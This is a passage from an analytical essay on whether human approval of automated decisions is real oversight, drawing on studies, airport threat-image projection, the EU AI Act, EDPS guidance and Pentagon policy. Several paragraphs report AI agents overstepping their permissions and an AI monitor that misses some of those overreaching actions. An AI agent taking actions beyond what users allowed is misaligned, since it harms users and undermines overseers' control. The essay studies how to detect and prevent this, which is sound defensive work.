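Skills gained in training can also fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators of a highly automated system get so little practice that they are least prepared when they have to step in. They draw on earlier research and did not test the claim themselves, but their argument suggests that an operator who only approves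 labels should regularly identify some tracks unaided.

### Fewer requests, sorted by consequence

The most obvious way to keep approval from becoming routine is to ask for it less often, saving the prompts for actions that matter. Evidence from hospitals supports this. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the hospital that displayed alerts in tiers by severity, and 10% at the hospital that displayed them all in the same way.

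They also accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's system didn't let them override the most severe alerts. The comparison of moderate alerts is therefore fairer, though the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

Yan's experiment is less encouraging. For 44 of the participants, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and asked them about the other ten, including all seven that overreached and should have been refused. They still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among participants who decided on all 18.

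Both results could be right, because anyone can handle 18 prompts. Reducing the number of requests should help a reviewer who has 300 of them and time for only 160, but it may do little for someone who has enough time and doesn't recognise a bad request.

Some actions need no advance approval because people can undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the combined result once instead of approving each command. The system interrupts only for sensitive steps that can't be undone, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision.

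An air base can let the system turn a camera towards a track or tell the crew to get ready without approval, though it can't hold a missile in a temporary area. Operators would then have to approve only firing and jamming, where their attention matters most.

### Rules set in advance

People could also make decisions once, while they are calm, and let the system apply them later. Yan tested this with 35 participants. Before a simulated day, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

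Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw when asked. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% among participants who decided on every action separately. The adjusted difference was 20 percentage points (95% interval from 8 to 32).

Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases.

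Participants sometimes approved actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they had then chosen "ask" for that kind of action.

A rule can protect people from the pressure of the moment only if it leaves them nothing to decide. "Never authorise on the camera alone when the lens is fogged" would do that, whereas "take care when the lens is fogged" still relies on the tired operator's judgement. But a firm rule also applies in cases that should be exceptions. The "never" rules of participants in Yan's study blocked 11 actions that the task required, much as the hospital block on two drugs delayed treatment for patients who needed them.

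### A new look and a rested reviewer

If people stop noticing a prompt because it always looks the same, designers can vary its appearance. In the brain-scanning experiment by Vance and colleagues, people's attention faded much less when the warnings varied in appearance. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about risky permissions. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the appearance kept changing.

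Another method is to make people interact with the important part of the message. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box until they had learned to ignore it, then put an instruction in one of its fields. People were more likely to notice the instruction when the design drew their attention to that field, for instance by making them interact with it before they could continue. This fits the evidence on retyping a patient's details, which also made people look up the important fact.

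Both methods address only habituation. A new colour or a forced interaction doesn't make errors more common or give the reviewer more time, and the interaction takes up some of the time they have. At the air base, changing the layout would also be risky, because an operator under pressure relies on "Reject" being in the same place. It would be safer to keep the buttons where they are and vary how the screen highlights a fault.

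Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and adding friction at important points. In the brain-scanning study, attention partly recovered between days, which gives some support for rest. But Anthropic's figures suggest that rotation has limits. Even if a new tester had taken over before every 50th prompt, testers might have kept catching only about 17% of dangerous commands.

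Rotation also adds no capacity unless the base hires more people. Two operators who split an eight-hour shift still have time for at most 160 three-minute reviews between them, and the handover takes up some of that time.

### Moving the risk to the filter

Asking people for approval less often requires a filter to decide when to ask. If the filter lets a dangerous request through, nobody reviews it, so critics can fairly say that filtering moves the risk to the filter.

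Anthropic tested its own filter, an AI model that reads each proposed action and the user's instructions. The filter blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the filter does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

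In the later experiment with paid testers, the filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the filter had allowed, so adding human review of that quality to the filter would have achieved almost nothing. Careful human review might add much more, but the filter has to leave enough time for it.

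The capacity calculation shows how the two could work together. Suppose 10 of the 300 requests are wrong. A reviewer who picks 160 at random properly reviews 5.3 of the wrong ones on average. Suppose instead that a filter selects 60 requests for review and misses 17% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then sees 8.3 of the wrong requests on average, and reviewing all 60 takes only three hours. The other five hours allow 100 random checks among the 240 requests that the filter passed, which find another 0.7 wrong requests on average. In total, about nine of the ten wrong requests get a proper review.

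That is a large improvement, and the random checks would also give early warning of a failing filter. But the remaining errors are the ones the filter can't detect, and an attacker who learns what it lets through can exploit the same gap repeatedly.

A filter's confidence can't be relied on to identify its mistakes either. Yan also built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, so that a rule such as "never delete" could apply to all of them. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence results to a person reduced this only to 11%, because most of its mistakes had high confidence scores.

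Suppose the air base lets the system act on any "drone" label with a score above 0.9 and sends the rest to the operator. On the foggy morning, the score is still 0.92, so the operator sees none of the 280 labels and the crew fires at 120 birds. The filter would depend on the same blinded sensors as the label, so it should also use the fault notices and send any track with an active fault to the operator, whatever its score. That brings back the long queue on the mornings when labels are least reliable, so the base would need extra staff on those mornings.

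### When the lens is always fogged

The notices on the first screen are also prompts that operators may stop reading. No experiment seems to have tested such fault notices over weeks of use, but evidence on repeated reminders and security warnings suggests that operators will pay less attention to these notices over time, especially if the same fault is nearly always present.

Operators may even be right to pay less attention to a notice that appears often. Suppose the camera is fogged and the radar jammed on one day in ten, and a notice appears on those days. Across all days, 88% of "drone" labels are right, but on days with a notice only 57% are. If the same faults are present on nine days in ten, 60% of labels are right overall, so seeing the notice lowers the operator's estimate only to 57%. The notice is still accurate, but the operator learns almost nothing from it. A day without a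 notice is now more informative, because 92% of labels are right on those rare days.

A sensor that is degraded most of the time therefore needs different treatment. Engineers have plenty of recordings of a constant fault to calibrate on, so the system can show 0.57 as its normal score. It can list the fault on a permanent status line and use the first screen only for changes, such as jamming from a new direction. Operators would then see fewer notices, and each would give them a reason to decide differently.

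A system that shows only changes can miss a sensor's slow deterioration. If it compares the camera's condition with the previous day's, the lens can get a little worse every day without ever triggering a notice. The comparison needs a fixed reference, such as the camera's performance when engineers last calibrated the score.

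## How can anyone tell whether approval is more than a formality?

The approval rate shows very little about whether operators at an air base still check the labels, though the base will probably look at it first because the log already contains it. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time and a reviewer sees 200 of its outputs. A perfect reviewer would approve 196, and an inattentive one would approve all 200.

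Even that difference can disappear by chance, because about one batch in 57 contains no wrong outputs, and a perfect reviewer would then approve everything too. A reviewer could also reach an approval rate of exactly 98% by rejecting every fiftieth output without reading it, which would catch about one real error every 12 or 13 batches.

The same difficulty arises with real figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the police judged. Settling those doubts would require knowing how often VioGén was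 right. If it was right in 80% of cases, police followed at least 15 wrong recommendations in every 100 cases, but if it was right in 95%, they may have followed none.

Auditors could look for mistakes among past decisions, but they would need a large sample. If they re-examine 10% of the 200 outputs, they will find 0.4 wrong ones on average.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a wrong output that testers insert on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it. At the air base, it could be a recording of a gull labelled "drone". The testers know the right answer, so they can count how many of these labels the operator refuses to authorise.

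Suppose an operator catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, or 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is (0.798 ± 0.143)/1.096, or about 60% to 86%. The operator might therefore miss anywhere from one error in seven to two in five.

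At two seeded errors a day, it would take 20 days to reach 40. Narrowing the margin of error to about five points would take roughly 290 seeded errors, or nearly five months, so the base should be slow to judge individuals. Someone who catches 24 of 40 scores 15 points lower than a colleague who catches 30, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points. Results for a whole crew become useful much sooner.

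A catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors got through. If the operator catches 75% of errors and last month rejected six labels that later proved wrong, there were probably about eight wrong labels, and about two got through. The limits of the interval give a range of one to four. This calculation works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

The base also has to count how often operators reject correct labels, because someone who rejects everything catches every seeded error. It could mix in 40 recorded drones with correct labels. If an operator rejects 30 of the wrong labels, rejecting only four of the correct ones would show that they can tell the difference, while rejecting 30 would show that they can't.

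The EDPS describes a European study that tested how 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending responded to two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, which an overall approval rate would not have shown.

Seeding errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. The experiments with rare search targets showed that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If 2% of labels are wrong and the base seeds as many again, operators see errors almost twice as often and may become more alert. That is welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues.

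### Three things to look for in ordinary work

The base can also use its log to check whether approvals fall when a source notice appears. In clear air, 92% of "drone" labels are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 92% of them. With the camera fogged and the radar jammed, the same reviewer would approve 57%. If an operator still approves 92% in those conditions, the notices aren't affecting the decisions.

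But a fall in approvals doesn't prove that the operator is judging well. Suppose an operator reads the notices and then rejects or holds 43% of the labels at random. Out of 280 labels, this operator approves 160, as many as the perfect reviewer, but about 69 of those are for birds. The operator also rejects or holds the labels for about 69 real drones. The base therefore needs to know what the objects were, either from later identification or from seeded tracks.

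Comparing operators' responses to different faults also helps. An operator who understands the notices should become much more cautious when fog and jamming occur together, but hardly more cautious when a fault barely affects accuracy.

Review time is useful mainly when compared with each track's difficulty. Suppose four tracks in five are easy. One operator spends 10 seconds on each easy track and 40 on each hard one, while another spends 16 seconds on every track. Both average 16 seconds, but only the first slows down when there is more to examine. Someone other than the operator has to decide which tracks are hard, for example by having several experts label recordings and noting where they disagree.

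Very short approval times are more informative than long ones. The three notices in the original example contain 14 words, which take most people over three seconds to read, so an operator who authorises the track after one second can't have read them all. An operator who takes a minute may have studied the evidence or been interrupted.

The third check is to ask the operator, soon after a decision, which input was degraded. An operator who guesses among four possible answers will be right 25% of the time. An operator who is right 70% of the time, and guesses whenever unsure, knew the answer in 60% of cases, because 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70.

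Operators can remember a notice without using it. The players in the checkpoint experiment knew that their map was out of date, but the warning made no detectable difference to how many friends they shot. Frequent questions may also lead operators to memorise the notices just to answer correctly. Asking questions after only a few randomly chosen tracks would limit this, and a follow-up question about how the fault affected the decision would be harder to prepare for.

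### Test images at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Almost none of the bags that security officers X-ray contain a bomb, and officers who never see one may stop looking carefully. Threat image projection adds a recorded image of a threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that officers get one message when they find a projected item and another if they don't respond within a set time. They also get a message if they report a threat where the machine has projected nothing, because the threat may be real.

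The idea predates airport screening. In *One Year Later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 work by the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed similar suggestions for people monitoring radar and inspecting factory goods.

In an early American test plan, Maguire and Dunn set out to evaluate whether projected images improve and sustain officers' performance on the CTX 5000, a scanner that automatically looks for explosives and raises an alarm. The officer then has to tell harmless bags that set off the alarm from real threats, much as the airspace operator at the air base has to tell birds labelled "drone" from drones.

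Projected images work as a measuring tool, and many airports use them to test how well officers detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They can reveal changes that a count of cleared bags would miss. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projected images at airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. An air base therefore has reason to record when in a shift each seeded error appears, because an average over eight hours could hide poor performance in the final hour.

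It is much harder to show that officers who do well on projected bombs would also find more real ones, because real bombs are too rare for anyone to compare the two detection rates at an ordinary checkpoint.

Some of the images may also look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. Officers may learn to spot the editing instead of the bomb. Suppose half of the images look fake, and officers catch 95% of those but only 60% of the ones that look real. Their score would be about 78%, well above the 60% they would achieve against real threats.

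The air base would have the same problem if seeded tracks moved too smoothly or lacked the usual radar noise. Recordings of real birds and drones would be harder to recognize as tests than computer-generated tracks, as long as the time stamps, weather and sensor notices matched current conditions. Footage of a gull in sunshine, for example, would be recognizable as a test on a foggy morning.

### When a planted track looks real

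An airport officer who misses a projected bomb sees a message, and the passenger collects the bag. But if an airspace operator authorises a planted "drone", the system has to stop that authorisation before it reaches the crew, who may otherwise fire at empty sky or at a real aircraft that happens to be there.

The opposite mistake is at least as dangerous. An operator who knows about the seeding may think a real drone on a strange course is a test. A message right after each seeded track limits the confusion but doesn't help during the decision.

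The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular seeding, which it calls "anomaly injections", but only where this neither harms operators' performance nor affects anyone outside. At the air base, that probably rules out seeding while an unidentified object is approaching, so the base would test its operators mostly in quiet periods, when they are likely to do best. A separate simulator session with ten tracks at once could cover the busy periods, though operators would know it was an exercise.

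Operators may also distrust managers who plant mistakes for them to miss, especially if a low score affects their careers. They might then reject doubtful labels to protect themselves, which would delay the response to real drones. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the cause of a failure rather than someone to blame. If half the crew misses the same planted mistake, the screen is probably the cause.

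Targets can spoil the other measures too. The EDPS lists override frequency among its suggested indicators, along with the error detection rate. If supervisors required operators to reject 5% of labels, they could meet the target by rejecting every twentieth one. Targets for speed can do more harm. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

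### A trial before deployment

All these measures apply to a system already in use. Before relying on the interface, the base should compare it with simpler versions, because each comparison can test one of the three claims behind the design.

| Version | What the operator sees | Approval step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full design | Source notices, then the label and score | Tap the best evidence, then decide |
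| No notices | The label and score only | Tap the best evidence, then decide |
| Reversed order | The label and score, then the source notices | Tap the best evidence, then decide |
| One click | Source notices, then the label and score | One click |

Each of the other versions differs from the full design in one respect. If operators authorise fewer birds with the full design than without the notices, but at least as many drones, the notices help. If they do equally well with the order reversed, the base can arrange the screens however operators prefer.

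The testers should randomly assign each operator to one of the four versions and give every group the same recorded tracks. They should count the right and wrong labels that operators authorise, count the calls to the lookout, and time each decision. Each operator should use only one version, although having everyone try all four would be simpler. Operators who switched would carry habits from one version to the next, and the trial is meant partly to measure those habits.

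The trial has to be fairly large. Suppose operators authorise 25% of the wrong labels with the full design and 35% with another version. If every decision were independent, the testers would need about 325 wrong labels per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one operator's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the testers have to multiply that number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wrong labels each operator sees and ρ is the correlation between one operator's decisions. With 50 wrong labels per operator and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so each version needs about 1,920 wrong labels. That requires 39 operators per version, or 156 for all four versions.

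A single base is unlikely to have 156 operators, so either several bases would have to run the trial together or one base would have to test for a larger effect. Detecting a difference of 20 points instead of 10 would require only 11 operators per version.

The trial also has to last long enough for habits to form. In clear air, where 8% of "drone" labels are wrong, an operator must review 625 labels to see 50 wrong ones. That is about 21 labels a shift over 30 shifts. Attention to security warnings declined within a single working week, and the version that works best in the first week could be the worst by the sixth, so the testers should compare those two weeks rather than average them.

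Testing operators through several weeks of clear weather and then a first foggy morning would show whether they still read a notice after a long run of empty screens. Some tracks should have a fault that barely affects accuracy. Others should have a fault that the system hasn't detected, to find out whether operators treat an empty list as proof that the data are good.

Operators may be more careless in a simulator than on duty because nobody can die there, or more careful because they know someone is watching. The base would still need to insert deliberate errors after deployment to learn which.

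### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to the air base. It covers many civilian systems in areas such as employment, education and border control.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. A list of degraded inputs would be a sensible way to meet part of this requirement, but the article doesn't specifically require one. It also doesn't generally require active approval, so a system that acts by itself and has a "Stop" button could comply.

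Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system. Awareness is a weak standard because someone can know all about automation bias and still approve a wrong label. In the medical trial described earlier, teaching people to question their own reasoning did not reduce diagnostic biases. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require tests with seeded errors.

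Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. It requires a form of management by consent in which nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" matters because only 1% of the required double-checks in the children's hospital were independent. However, the rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

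None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

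The EDPS goes further than Article 14, but only as advice. Its 2025 paper offers no legal interpretation, and its 2026 checklist is for self-assessment, not for proving compliance. The EDPS wants systems to stop or change what they are doing when conditions exceed their abilities, and to tell users clearly, which is similar to the first screen of the airspace interface. The EDPS also recommends confidence scores.

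The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether operators should record their own judgement before they see the system's. For high-stakes decisions, it describes a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's answer. Its checklist also includes a maximum workload for each shift and regular tests of how operators decide without the system.

The 2025 paper defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions, rather than a procedural formality. It also calls for standard measures of whether overseers detect and correct errors. The checklist suggests some measures, including operators' accuracy and speed on injected anomalies, but sets no pass mark, so an organisation could complete it even if its reviewers catch only a third of the errors.

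Aviation guidance places more emphasis on the state of the inputs. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers should monitor whether a system is operating within the conditions it was designed for and indicate to users how reliable its output is. This matches the first two screens fairly well. But the guidance is for civil aviation, and it doesn't require consent before every action because it covers several ways of dividing work between people and AI.

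### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's own policy, Directive 3000.09, would be the most relevant to an American air base. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The word "appropriate" can be read broadly. The directive covers both weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected and weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it doesn't require approval of each shot. It does require an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them feedback on the system's status. That feedback could report a jammed radar, though the directive doesn't require a notice before each decision.

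The Pentagon has recognised the danger of bad inputs since at least 2012, when its directive listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that can lead to attacks on the wrong target, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive's tests are meant to show that a weapon works as intended. But a weapon could pass them all while its operators approved every label without reading it, unless the testers also deliberately included some wrong labels.

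The policy may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision schedule. The annual reviews would be a good time to add evidence from seeded errors, but they could also loosen the rules. In a letter to the defence secretary, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

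Congress may put the main principle into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the principle by rewriting its own directive, but the wording would still include no way to measure that judgement.

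The US military is preparing for systems that act without prior approval. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reviewed a revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the air base adopted such systems, it would have no approvals to count. Testers would instead have to plant wrong actions and measure how many the operator stops in time.
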